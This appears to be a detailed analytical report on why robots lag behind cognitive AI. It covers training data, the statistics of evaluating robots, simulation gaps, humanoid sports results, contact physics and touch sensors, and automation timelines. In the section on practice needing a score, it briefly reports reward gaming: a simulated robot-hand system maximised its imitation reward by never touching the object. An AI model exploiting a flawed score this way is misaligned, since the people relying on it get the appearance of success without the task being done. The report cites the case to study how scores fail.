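Goldberg doubts that companies can collect enough data to end the shortage. Video doesn't show the exact movements in three dimensions. Simulation works well for running and acrobatics but had not worked for useful manual tasks. Docca says that simulation is now helping robots learn to align gears and connect cables, so this objection may be weakening. Teleoperation gives the right kind of data, but Goldberg notes that eight hours of work produces only eight hours of recordings.

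How serious the data shortage is depends on how many people collect the data. Working 2,000 hours a year each, 1,000 operators would take over 400 years to collect 100,000 years of data by teleoperation. With 88,000 operators and as many robots, it would take five years. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion. That is a huge sum for a robotics start-up, but the largest technology companies could afford it if they were confident the approach would work.

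Goldberg instead proposes using "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning physics, mathematics and explicit models of the surroundings, to make a robot good enough at one job that customers buy it. Those customers would then be paying for the robot to collect data as it worked, and it would improve with that data. His examples are Waymo's robotaxis and the package-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded.

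He presents this as a middle course between two sides of the field. In 2025 he said that most roboticists still believed in engineering, while many younger researchers believed that data is enough, and most of the money went to that approach. The most reliable systems of 2026 mostly support his view. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, works in a space that engineers arranged around it. NVIDIA's toy assembly also combined a learned model with separate planning and other tools, though a trained reasoning model did the planning.

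The weak point of Goldberg's plan is the variety of its data. Robots that sort packages will collect an enormous amount of data, but only about that task. Waymo can use nearly everything its cars record because they all do the same job on different streets. If Lin and colleagues are right that new places and objects matter much more than repetition, data from a thousand sorting robots in similar warehouses would do little to help a robot work in a kitchen. Goldberg's approach should therefore produce excellent specialized robots sooner than a general-purpose one.

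Dream Labs hopes to get varied training data by selling to households and small teams. It says that a pair of robot arms now costs as little as $2,000 and that seven types of wheeled, two-armed robot sell for under $15,000 each. Its model Dream-1 is meant to make such robots useful from the first day, so that people buy them before anyone has collected data on that robot. The company bases this hope partly on an earlier model, DreamZero, which could attempt unfamiliar tasks after 30 minutes of data from a new robot. But its evidence for Dream-1 is mainly selected videos, which don't show how often the robot fails.

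### If the data keeps growing

Recordings of people are growing much faster than recordings of robots. Build AI, a company that puts cameras on factory workers' heads, published 10,000 hours of video in November 2025, 100,000 in December and about a million by April 2026, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*. *Egocentric-100K*, the December release, averages about seven hours per worker. NVIDIA has a million hours of its own and has published a tenth of them.

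At that rate of growth, the gap in hours would soon disappear. GR00T 2's 50 years of data would have to grow 2,000-fold to reach 100,000 years. That would take 11 years if the data doubled annually, and a little over three if it grew tenfold each year. Fewer than half a million workers could record that much by wearing cameras for one working year. It would be harder to find enough varied work to film than to record enough hours.

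The hypothesis also implies that performance should keep rising. A 2,000-fold increase is 11 doublings, so closing the remaining 30 points on NVIDIA's 72 tasks would require slightly less than three points per doubling, under a third of the gain in EgoScale. That is plausible, although the last few points are usually the hardest, and those 72 tasks are a small part of what people do with their hands.

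If data is the main obstacle, robots should learn the most heavily filmed work first. Build AI's December recordings show assembly, sorting, packaging and machining, so robots should get better at factory jobs before plumbing or house wiring, which happen in cramped places that few people film. The number of demonstrations needed for a new task should also keep falling, including for tasks that take an hour rather than half a minute.

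Turning a small object in the fingers would be the hardest test of whether more data can close the gap. Fingers often hide the object from the camera, and video doesn't record the pressure that keeps it from slipping. If robots get much better at this as human video grows from hundreds of thousands of hours to many millions, a shortage of data was probably the main obstacle. If they improve only at tasks where video shows everything that matters, more video won't be enough, and they will need recordings of touch, better hands or a better way of learning.

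## Does the difficulty of evaluating robots slow progress or hide it?

The difficulty of evaluating robots both slows progress and hides it, but it explains only part of the gap between robot manipulation and cognitive AI. A computer can check proofs or test programs millions of times, and developers can train a model on the results. A robot's attempt takes minutes, and a person usually has to put the objects back and judge whether the robot succeeded. Developers therefore struggle to tell which changes improve a robot, and outsiders have to rely on small tests and promotional videos.

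### Practice needs a score

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan suggests that a lack of "verifiers" holds AI back. The same could be true of robots, which have no automatic way to check whether they have folded a shirt neatly.

Developers have one automatic score, the difference between a policy's movements and a human operator's, but *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that it poorly predicts whether the policy will succeed. A policy can stay within a few millimeters of the operator's movements on average and still miss a keyhole. Vision-language models could score attempts instead, but *RoboReward* (2026) found that they are much worse at this than at scoring text or images.

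A system trained on a flawed score can also learn the wrong behavior. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) describes a simulated system that was rewarded for imitating a person's movements. The reward was highest if the hand never touched the object, because contact disturbed the motion.

Scores are more dependable in simulation because the software tracks every object's position. Abuelsamen found that 54 of 113 learning methods for robot hands use reinforcement learning in simulators, which can run thousands of attempts at once. Reinforcement learning also produced the controllers that clearly beat GPT-6 Astra at turning objects in the fingers. Automatic scoring therefore helps a great deal where the simulation is realistic enough, but cloth and liquids are still hard to simulate.

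On real robots, a million attempts at six minutes each would take 100,000 hours. Paying someone $20 an hour to supervise every attempt would cost $2 million. A large company could afford that for one valuable task, but not for each of the thousands of things people do with their hands.

### How many attempts does a comparison need?

Suppose a policy succeeds 50% of the time and a new version succeeds 60% of the time. The developer doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them from attempts. By the usual standard, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real one. The number of attempts needed for each policy is about

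*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. For 50% and 60%, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

| True success rates | Attempts for each policy | Robot time for both, at six minutes an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | About 1,560 | 312 hours |
| 50% and 60% | About 385 | 77 hours |
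| 50% and 70% | About 91 | 18 hours |
| 50% and 90% | About 17 | 3 hours |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times the work. Six minutes per attempt is reasonable for a task with a careful reset, though simple tasks are quicker. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing the VLA OpenVLA against its rivals took more than 2,500 attempts and 100 hours of labor, or about two and a half minutes per attempt.

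A language model can answer several hundred questions in parallel within minutes. Kelly and colleagues collected nearly 59,000 answers from 18 models for *Humanity's First Exam*. One robot taking six minutes per attempt would need eight months of continuous work to make that many attempts.

Most robotics researchers run far fewer attempts than the table requires. Abuelsamen found that 89 of the 113 methods had results from real robots, but the papers for 19 of those methods never gave the number of attempts. Among the 39 with a clear count for each task or condition, the median was 15, which is barely enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 90% one. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. Despite the 18-point difference, there was still an 11% chance that the second policy was better.

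Better statistics can reduce the work of evaluating robots. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that gives partial credit and lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needed up to 70% fewer attempts than a test with a fixed number of attempts.

### What careful testing looks like

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the most careful robot studies so far. The researchers pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on individual tasks, and compared it with models trained from scratch on the same tasks. The study covers 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

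Each policy made 50 real attempts, or usually 200 simulated ones, at each task under each set of conditions. In the real tests, evaluators ran the policies in random order from the same starting arrangement, without knowing which one was running. To put the objects back accurately, they matched the live camera view to an image of the intended scene. They also recorded milestones, such as grasping an apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real attempts and disagreed about success in only 2.3% of those.

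The fine-tuned model did better overall. In simulation, it was clearly better at 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and at 10 of 16 when the researchers changed conditions such as lighting and textures. It needed a third to a fifth as much task data to match a model trained from scratch. But without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was not consistently better than the single-task models.

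Partial credit also revealed more differences on five long real-world tasks, such as slicing an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor. Task progress showed a clear difference on four of them, compared with two for success rates.

Even this study left open how much its results depended on chance in training. A second model trained on the same data might have done better or worse, but repeating the training often enough to find out would have been very expensive. After the tests, the researchers also discovered a data-processing error in the pretraining. Repeating the real-world tests would have been too expensive, so they checked the error's effect only in simulation, where it was small under normal conditions.

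The study could also miss modest improvements. With 50 attempts per policy on a single task, the formula above gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. Because most robotics papers use fewer attempts, the researchers warned of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

### Can simulation replace real attempts?

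Simulated success rates are unreliable estimates of real ones and can be too high or too low. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that every policy it tested did 9 to 31 percentage points better in simulation. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real bin was lighter and easier to knock out of place. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were usually 7 to 14 points too low. Abuelsamen cites a far larger error from AutoEval, where a policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones.

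Simulators are better at showing which policy is best. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, with weaker evidence for opening and closing things. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physics simulator with a model that generates video of the effects of the robot's movements. Its scores for eight policies correlated at 0.99 with real results, and the whole test took 100 hours on one H100 chip.

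These correlations can make a test look better than it is, because policies that range from very poor to good are easy to rank. The correlations are lower when the policies are similar. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) gives simulated and real success rates on RoboDojo for nine robot models, and the two rankings have a correlation of only about 0.58. One model came second on real robots and joint seventh in simulation. But it succeeded in fewer than 5% of its real attempts, so a few lucky successes could have moved it up several places. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from having too few real attempts.

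### Can a model judge success?

A model trained to judge whether a robot has succeeded at a task can be very accurate on a familiar type of robot. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model on more than 52,000 recordings. It was 95% accurate on new recordings of the same type of robot, giving successes and failures equal weight. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it was no better at telling successes from failures than it had been before training.

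General-purpose judges make more mistakes. *OSCAR* (2026) tested one on 100 real clips, half of them successes, and it agreed with people on 78. It accepted 10% of the failures and missed about a third of the successes. If a policy's true success rate is *s*, this judge will report about

0.66*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*).

The judge would score a policy that succeeds 50% of the time at 38%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time at about 44%. This shrinks the 10-point difference to less than 6 points, so detecting it would take about 1,200 attempts per policy instead of 385. The extra attempts might still be worthwhile if the robot could make them unattended.

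Judging generated video adds more errors. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 82% of the original clips correctly, but only about 65% of model-generated clips. RoboWorld's strong correlation suggests that many of these errors average out across a large test, but a robot learning from individual attempts would receive a lot of bad feedback.

### Automatic resets and shared robots

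AutoEval automates judging whether an attempt succeeded and resetting the scene afterward. Zhou and colleagues trained a judge on about 1,000 images and a separate policy on about 100 demonstrations to undo each attempt, for example by closing a drawer that the robot had opened. The system ran about 500 attempts a day and needed human help about three times. At that rate, comparing a policy that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 60% of the time would take about a day and a half.

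The method works only for tasks a robot can undo, such as taking a toy out of a sink, and not for tasks like slicing an apple.

Testing robots in many places requires people to run the tests. *RoboArena* (2025) asked evaluators at different institutions to choose their own tasks and compare pairs of policies without knowing which was which. But *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to assess policies often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

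*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used up to 30 full-time operators. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, they made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. The local evaluators made up the tasks, so developers could not train for them. General-purpose language models made more progress than vision-language-action models (VLAs) in 394 of 901 direct comparisons and less in 265. Earlier evidence that language models could compete with VLAs had come mostly from simulation.

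No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories. Nguyen and colleagues then gave each VLA 100 demonstrations per task, recorded in the same place as the test. The best VLAs now averaged success rates of 82% to 94% on the three types of robot arm, but none completed a task on a humanoid.

### How demonstrations mislead

Both the 13% and the 94% are legitimate results, but either one alone would give the wrong idea of what robots can do. The choice of task matters just as much. After fine-tuning, one VLA opened a drawer in every attempt but never put a marker in a holder. Another put the marker in its holder 88% of the time but never opened the drawer. Either developer could have made an impressive video by showing only the task its model did well.

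Videos give a company even more control over what viewers see. Newman notes that a company can arrange the scene to avoid anything its robot can't handle, and edit the footage to make the robot look faster and more reliable. He was suspicious of one impressive video because it had so many camera cuts. The playback speed varied in Skild AI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case, so Rivière and Denain had trouble judging how fast the robot was.

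Tests can also make robots look worse than they are. The Toyota researchers made their tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, because policies are easiest to compare when they neither always fail nor always succeed. Counting only complete successes also hides progress. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one VLA got a laptop nearly closed in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed in only seven. A small improvement at the end of the movement could more than triple its success rate, making progress look sudden.

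Experts can underestimate robots too, as Holson admitted to Scientific American after the Robot Olympics. His mistake became obvious because he had published the tasks before anyone attempted them. If Physical Intelligence had chosen the same tasks itself, viewers could not have known how many other tasks it had tried and left out.

A fixed list written by outsiders shows the failures too, but it works less well once developers start training for the listed tasks. Using a new task for each comparison, as Nguyen and colleagues did, avoids that problem but makes results harder to compare from year to year. It is probably best to use both and have someone other than the developer run the attempts.

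### How much of the gap can evaluation explain?

Something other than the difficulty of evaluation must account for much of the gap between AI's performance at office work and at handling objects. Essays and research plans can't be checked automatically either, so if that were the main reason robots lag, AI should be about as bad at them as it is at handling objects. But Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements when Epoch AI graded its office work by hand, while no system in Nguyen and colleagues' open tests completed more than 13% of tasks in any category, though the two standards aren't equivalent.

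The difficulty of evaluating robots also can't hide a large breakthrough for long. A change that raised a robot's success rate from 10% to 90% would be obvious within a few attempts. Even detecting a 10-point improvement is affordable, since the 77 hours of supervision it requires would cost about $1,500 at $20 an hour.

The greater problem is that small improvements are hard to accumulate. A language-model developer can try hundreds of changes and keep those that add a point or two. A robotics company needs more than 300 hours of robot time to confirm a five-point gain on one task, and a change that helps with towels may do nothing for cables. Small laboratories that can't pay for this testing may build on results that were due only to luck.

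Proving that a robot is reliable enough for paid work takes even longer. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that after 20 successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 83%. By the same standard, a robot would need about 370 successes in a row to show that it is at least 99% reliable, and about 3,700 to show 99.9%. Companies such as DYNA, whose robots are already at work, can collect this evidence from ordinary operation, but a company with a new household robot has no operating record yet.

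The difficulty of evaluating robots probably distorts the picture of progress more than it slows progress, and on balance it makes robots look better than they are, because companies publish their successes. Success rates also don't show how slow robots are. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) found that the best of four robot models took about seven times as long to move each object between bins as a person operating the same arm remotely, so the arm could work much faster than it did under the model's control. Better evaluation would make this gap easier to see and help developers reduce it, but would not close it on its own.

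## Why did robots learn to run and dance before they could handle objects?

Robots learned to run and dance first largely because the ground is easy to simulate and small errors on it rarely matter. Developers could train running in simulation, where they could run many trials and score them automatically. Objects slide, bend and break in ways that simulators model poorly, and a robot often can't see where its fingers touch them. This contrast counts against evolutionary age as an explanation. It does less to distinguish between the other three explanations, which are a shortage of data, the difficulty of evaluation and the physics of contact.

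### Running, dancing and finding the way

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds. The next day it won the final in 8.64 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Longer races showed similar gains.

| Race | Winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Human record |
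|---|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 meters | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 meters | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s |

Better hardware explains part of the improvement. The robot's developers credit stronger joints and a more powerful electricity supply as well as better training, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's report *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026).

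Dancing improved just as quickly. Understanding AI reports that humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs at a televised gala in 2025. A year later, they performed martial arts with spins and backflips.

Navigation is further along and already in commercial use. Rivière and Denain report that mining companies run thousands of self-driving trucks in remote areas. They also mention NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which flew 72 times on Mars. Nobody could steer it from Earth during flight because radio signals take minutes to arrive.

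Locomotion still isn't fully reliable, though. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (March 2026) asked two leading developers whether their humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved.

A flat track is also the easiest place to run. In Beijing, the winner of the 400-meter race for smaller robots took about 46 seconds, including a penalty. Zhang and Chen (2026) reported in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* that the same team won the 400-meter obstacle race in 4 minutes 11 seconds, about five and a half times as long. Several sprinters, including the champion, also had trouble stopping and crashed into a padded barrier after the finish.

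The Games also had eight events for robot hands. In one, robots had five minutes to connect eight cables, turning each plug the right way up and pressing hard enough, according to 央视网's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会线缆连接预赛完赛 14支队伍进入决赛* (2026). Teams could use remote control, but the judges halved their score if they did. 北京日报's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026) reports that fully autonomous robots won four events: driving screws, weighing powder, stacking blocks and moving beans with tweezers. Remote-controlled robots apparently won the other four, which were hammering nails, opening bottles, unpacking boxes and connecting cables. If so, they must have scored at least twice as many points before the penalty as any autonomous rival.

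### Why a floor is easier than a bottle

When a robot runs, it pushes against the floor, which stays put. Brian Machado, who heads the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything". But a bottle moves when a robot touches it, and how far it moves depends on details the robot can't see.

Friction is a good example. A foot stays in place as long as

*F*ₛ ≤ *μF*ₙ

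where *F*ₛ is the sideways force on the foot, *F*ₙ is the force pressing it into the ground, and *μ* measures how much grip the surface gives. The robot doesn't need to know *μ* exactly, as long as it is high enough. But if a robot pushes a bottle across a table and lets go when it is moving at speed *v*, the bottle slides a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Here the exact value matters. At half a meter per second, the bottle slides 6.4 centimeters if *μ* is 0.20 and 5.1 centimeters if it is 0.25. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024) describes an example from Ken Goldberg in which a robot pushes a bottle in exactly the same way each time. The bottle always ends up somewhere slightly different, partly because of microscopic bumps in the table.

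Handling objects also leaves less room for error. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. The team that won the screw-driving event got its robot's positioning error below 0.1 millimeters, a thousand times smaller.

With a stiff robot, a small error in position can produce a large force. Roboticists can program an arm to behave as if a spring connected it to its target, so that, leaving out damping, it pushes with a force of

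*F* = *k*(*x*₀ − *x*)

where *x*₀ is the target position, *x* is the actual position and *k* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. Suppose the robot aims for a point 2 millimeters beneath a surface because it has misjudged where the surface is. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter, it presses with 20 newtons, about the weight of two kilograms. With a stiffness of 200, it presses with only 0.4 newtons.

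Kuindersma's example is a robot writing on a whiteboard. The imaginary spring should be soft toward the board, so the arm doesn't crush the pen, and stiff along the surface, so the letters are neat. Roboticists have known how to do this for more than 40 years, but to choose the settings they have to know a lot about the robot, its surroundings and the task. Most learned models control position instead and avoid large forces by moving slowly. Quanta Magazine notes that Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves gracefully when it touches only the floor, but very slowly when it grasps car parts.

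The fingers also often hide the contact from the camera. When a robot twists a bottle cap, the cap may be coming loose or the fingers may be slipping around it. These look much the same to a camera but call for different movements, according to 紫牛新闻's *通用大脑有了“手感”！* (2026), a Chinese news report.

These differences affect how developers can train robots. For running, they let a simulated humanoid practice an enormous number of times, then copy the resulting controller to a real robot. Earlier attempts to do this often broke the robot, because conventional motors couldn't withstand the impact of a mistake. Sangbae Kim at MIT solved that problem with electric motors that give way slightly under a sudden load, and told Quanta Magazine that "the hardware was the enabler". For handling objects, the simulator also has to predict how each object will slip, bend or jam. If those predictions are wrong,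 the robot learns movements that work only in simulation.

### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that robots would not learn to use their hands from video, because video leaves out touch and force. He was responding to Figure and Tesla, which had said they would train humanoids on recordings of people doing everyday tasks.

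Brooks accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but argues that in each case engineers had already worked out how to record the right information. Telephone engineers, for example, had studied which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. People had also developed cameras and writing long before AI, to see or read things from another place or time. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, send and replay touch.

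His evidence that hands need touch comes mainly from physiology. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, because she repeatedly failed to pick up a match and fumbled with the one she finally got hold of.

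The demonstration supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. The woman had just lost the sense of touch she had relied on all her life, yet she still lit the match. A lack of touch might therefore explain much of why robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, without making the tasks impossible.

Brooks also concedes that everyone had expected machines to need experience of the physical world before they could master language, and language models did without it. The same could happen with touch, as one reader objected in the comments. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works in an office, and that factory work and nursing demand much more of the hands. His best example is reaching into the inner pocket of a bag and recognizing what is there, which a camera outside the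 bag can't help with.

Brooks has a commercial interest in the debate, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

### Turning a key without touch

Brooks used Holson's first list of household challenges to show how far robots had to go. By that December, Physical Intelligence's robots had done most of them, including turning a key, with no force sensors. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot took about five times as long as a person. Brooks had told a reader that speed was not the issue and that current approaches would not be able to learn such tasks at all. The robot's success with the key is good evidence that his claim about learning was too strong.

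It doesn't refute the rest of his argument. Physical Intelligence trained the robot by teleoperation, not on video of people. The robot could also judge force from its wrist camera, which works only when the camera has a clear view of the fingers.

Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that her team was surprised by how far robots could get without sensing force. But she thought that even an internet-sized collection of recorded positions would very likely not be enough. Her view has some credibility because Google DeepMind's own robot models work mainly with positions.

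### What touch adds

Cheap touch sensors already exist. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes a 3D-printed skin called eFlesh that contains less than $5 worth of magnets and detects 95% of slips with unfamiliar objects. Combining recordings from different types of sensors is harder, because each type produces a different signal.

In November 2026 the Chinese company Robbyant released LingBot-Touch, a model that converts signals from three types of sensor into a common form. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* that they trained it on about 5,000 hours of touch recordings. Two-thirds came from people wearing sensor gloves, and the rest came from robot hands that people controlled remotely.

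The researchers then added LingBot-Touch to four robot models and tested them on 26 real tasks, such as closing a zipper and sorting objects by stiffness. The versions with and without touch trained on the same demonstrations, and each made 20 attempts per task. A separate test used reinforcement learning on 12 simulated tasks.

| Robot model or method | Success without touch | Success with LingBot-Touch |
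|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 21.6% | 35.6% |
| π0.5 | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| T-Rex | 45.4% | 68.6% |
| LingBot-VLA | 48.3% | 73.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, in simulation | 21% | 69% |

The gains are large, though the researchers chose tasks where they expected touch to matter. Even on those tasks, three of the four models succeeded almost half the time using vision and the robot's joint positions.

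Raw touch signals raised the robot models' average success by at most about half as much as LingBot-Touch did, and they lowered success on some tasks. π0.5 closed the zipper in 39% of attempts without touch, 15% with raw signals and 59% with LingBot-Touch. This fits Brooks's point that robots need touch in a form they can learn from. But it also fits the data explanation, because 5,000 hours is about 1% of the training data that NVIDIA used for GR00T 2.

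### What each explanation predicts

The order in which robots learned different skills is a test of all four explanations.

| Explanation | Running or handling first? | Which manual tasks first? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary age | Handling, because skilled hands are much younger than walking | Fine finger control, before grasping with the whole hand |
| Shortage of data | Running, because robots can practice it in simulation | Those with the most recordings |
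| Difficulty of evaluation | Running, because a simulator can measure speed and falls | Those a machine can score, such as plugging in a cable |
| Physics of contact | Running, because the floor stays still and small errors are harmless | Those that allow large errors, such as folding a towel |

Both predictions based on evolutionary age are wrong. The other three explanations all predict that running comes first, and they are hard to separate because one may cause the others. If simulators could model contact accurately, robots could practice handling objects as easily as they practice running, and the software could score every attempt. The physics of contact may therefore be the main reason data and scores are scarce.

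Robots fold towels for paying customers, but by February 2026 nobody had tried to have one wire up a complete PC. If evaluation were the main obstacle, robots should have mastered cables first, because a cable is much easier to score than a folded towel. The device either gets power or doesn't. The comparison therefore slightly favors the physics of contact over evaluation as the main obstacle. Folding, as Holson noted, tolerates errors of a centimeter or more, which suggests that tolerance for error matters more than whether an object changes shape.

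The comparison is imperfect, however. Many companies have recorded folding demonstrations, so a shortage of cable data could also explain why cables came later. And CATL's robots already plug flexible cables into battery packs.

Han and colleagues' simulated tasks are a better test because practice was easy and scoring was automatic. If robots lacked only data and scores, those without a sense of touch should have done well. They succeeded 21% of the time, so missing contact information must be a separate problem, at least for these tasks. But the tasks included grasping objects without vision, which is bound to be difficult without touch.

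Three further experiments could separate the explanations:

- **Data or touch:** Give one group of robots touch sensors and another group several times as many demonstrations without touch, at the same total cost. If the second group does as well at zippers and bottle caps, the shortage of data matters more.
- **Evaluation:** Let real robots without touch sensors practice plugging in cables day and night, with an electrical signal to score each attempt and a machine to pull the plug out again. If they soon become reliable with unfamiliar plugs, the main thing missing was a cheap way to score and repeat attempts.
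- **Simulation:** Train robot hands in a much more accurate simulator of contact. If they then improve as quickly as legs did, the physics of contact was holding robots back mainly by making simulated practice unreliable.

Remote control is already a partial test of whether robots need touch sensors. Operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, yet they can do a great deal with the same robot hands. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person controls it. In the tweezers event in Beijing, a student using remote control moved 71 beans, up from 33 about a week earlier. If a person can do a task through a robot that has no sense of touch, touch sensors aren't essential for that task. But the person already knows from years of handling things how hard to squeeze and when something is about to slip.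 Today's robots have to learn this from recordings that mostly leave it out.

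## How long might physical automation lag behind cognitive automation?

Robots may be able to do slow tasks that tolerate errors within a year or two of AI taking over ordinary office work. Skilled trades such as plumbing will probably take much longer, perhaps ten years or more, unless AI greatly speeds up robotics research. These estimates are for when a machine can first do the work. Widespread use will take longer, because companies have to build, install and repair robots, whereas they can copy software at almost no cost.

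### What each explanation implies

| If the main obstacle is | The lag depends on | Work that robots would do last |
|---|---|---|
| The evolutionary age of motor skill | How soon researchers find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's | Plumbing, car repair and surgery |
| A shortage of data | Spending on recordings, and the number of robots at work | Jobs in places that few people film, such as house wiring |
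| The difficulty of evaluation | How well simulators predict real results | Jobs with no automatic score and no easy reset, such as cooking |
| The physics of contact | Better hands, touch sensors and simulators | Jobs that need precise force, such as fitting tight connectors |
| Slow general-purpose models, because cognitive ability carries over | The speed and price of those models | Fast or delicate jobs |

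If evolution made motor skill hard, more recordings won't help much and the lag could last decades. But robots might then overtake people suddenly. In an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed how widely people differ in ability. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power, counting better software, to go from middling club player to world champion. People differ far less at handling objects. If, for illustration, that range were only threefold and machines improved tenfold a year on this scale, they would cross the human range in five years in chess but in six months in handling objects. Manual jobs might therefore become automatable late and close together, with little warning. Jobs such as plumbing also require years of acquired knowledge, which would spread the dates out somewhat.

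A shortage of data could end quickly too, because every working robot records more. Goldberg's 100,000 years of data comes to about 880 million hours. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would need 12 years to record that much, or about three and a half years if their number doubled annually. A million robots would need six weeks. The slow part would be finding paid work for the first ten thousand while they are still bad at most things. The work would also have to be varied, because a million robots that all sorted parcels would mostly record parcel sorting.

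If evaluation is the obstacle, better simulation shortens the lag. Suppose a company has ten robots that each run 20 hours a day. Confirming a five-point improvement on one task takes about 312 hours of robot time, so the company can check roughly 230 ideas a year. If it first used a simulator to discard nine ideas out of ten, it could cover 2,300 with the same robots. This works only if the company rarely discards a good idea because of a simulator error, and simulators are least reliable when the policies being compared are similar.

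If the physics of contact is the obstacle, the lag would depend on how quickly hardware improves. Newman notes that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robot fingertip, but none has made such tiny sensors durable enough for heavy use. Engineers have to build a new fingertip, wear it out and redesign it, and better software can speed up that process only to a limited extent.

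The lag could be shortest if cognitive ability carries over to physical tasks. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) argues that a model running in a data center could control any robot with an internet connection, so a software update could improve existing machines without new sensors or chips. Isola's evidence includes *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which tested several language models' control of a simulated humanoid, a robot arm and a real four-legged robot, among other bodies. Isola concedes that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems and may be less reliable. They also have to wait for each command, and a ten-second delay that is acceptable when picking up toys is too long for catching a falling glass.

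These explanations can all be right for different tasks, so there is unlikely to be a single lag.

### Erdil's list after two years

In December 2024 Erdil used the evolutionary argument to predict which jobs AI would automate early and which late.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early: abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research | Largely right for mathematics, partly right for AI research |
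| Early: software engineering | Largely right |
| Early: novels, music and digital art | Harder to score; AI produces a great deal of writing, but that doesn't mean it has replaced novelists |
| Early: large parts of senior management that people can do remotely | Not yet, on the limited evidence |
| Late: work by car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Right so far |

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that low-quality AI text is displacing human writing across the internet. Binder is much less impressed by AI as a manager, and compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand. This differs somewhat from Erdil's prediction that AI would make senior managers much more productive, but that people would keep the jobs for legal and social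 reasons.

The list deserves only modest credit because, by the end of 2024, language models were already writing useful code and Google DeepMind's systems had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The late entries don't favor the evolutionary argument over competing explanations, because plumbing also involves awkward contact and happens in places few people film.

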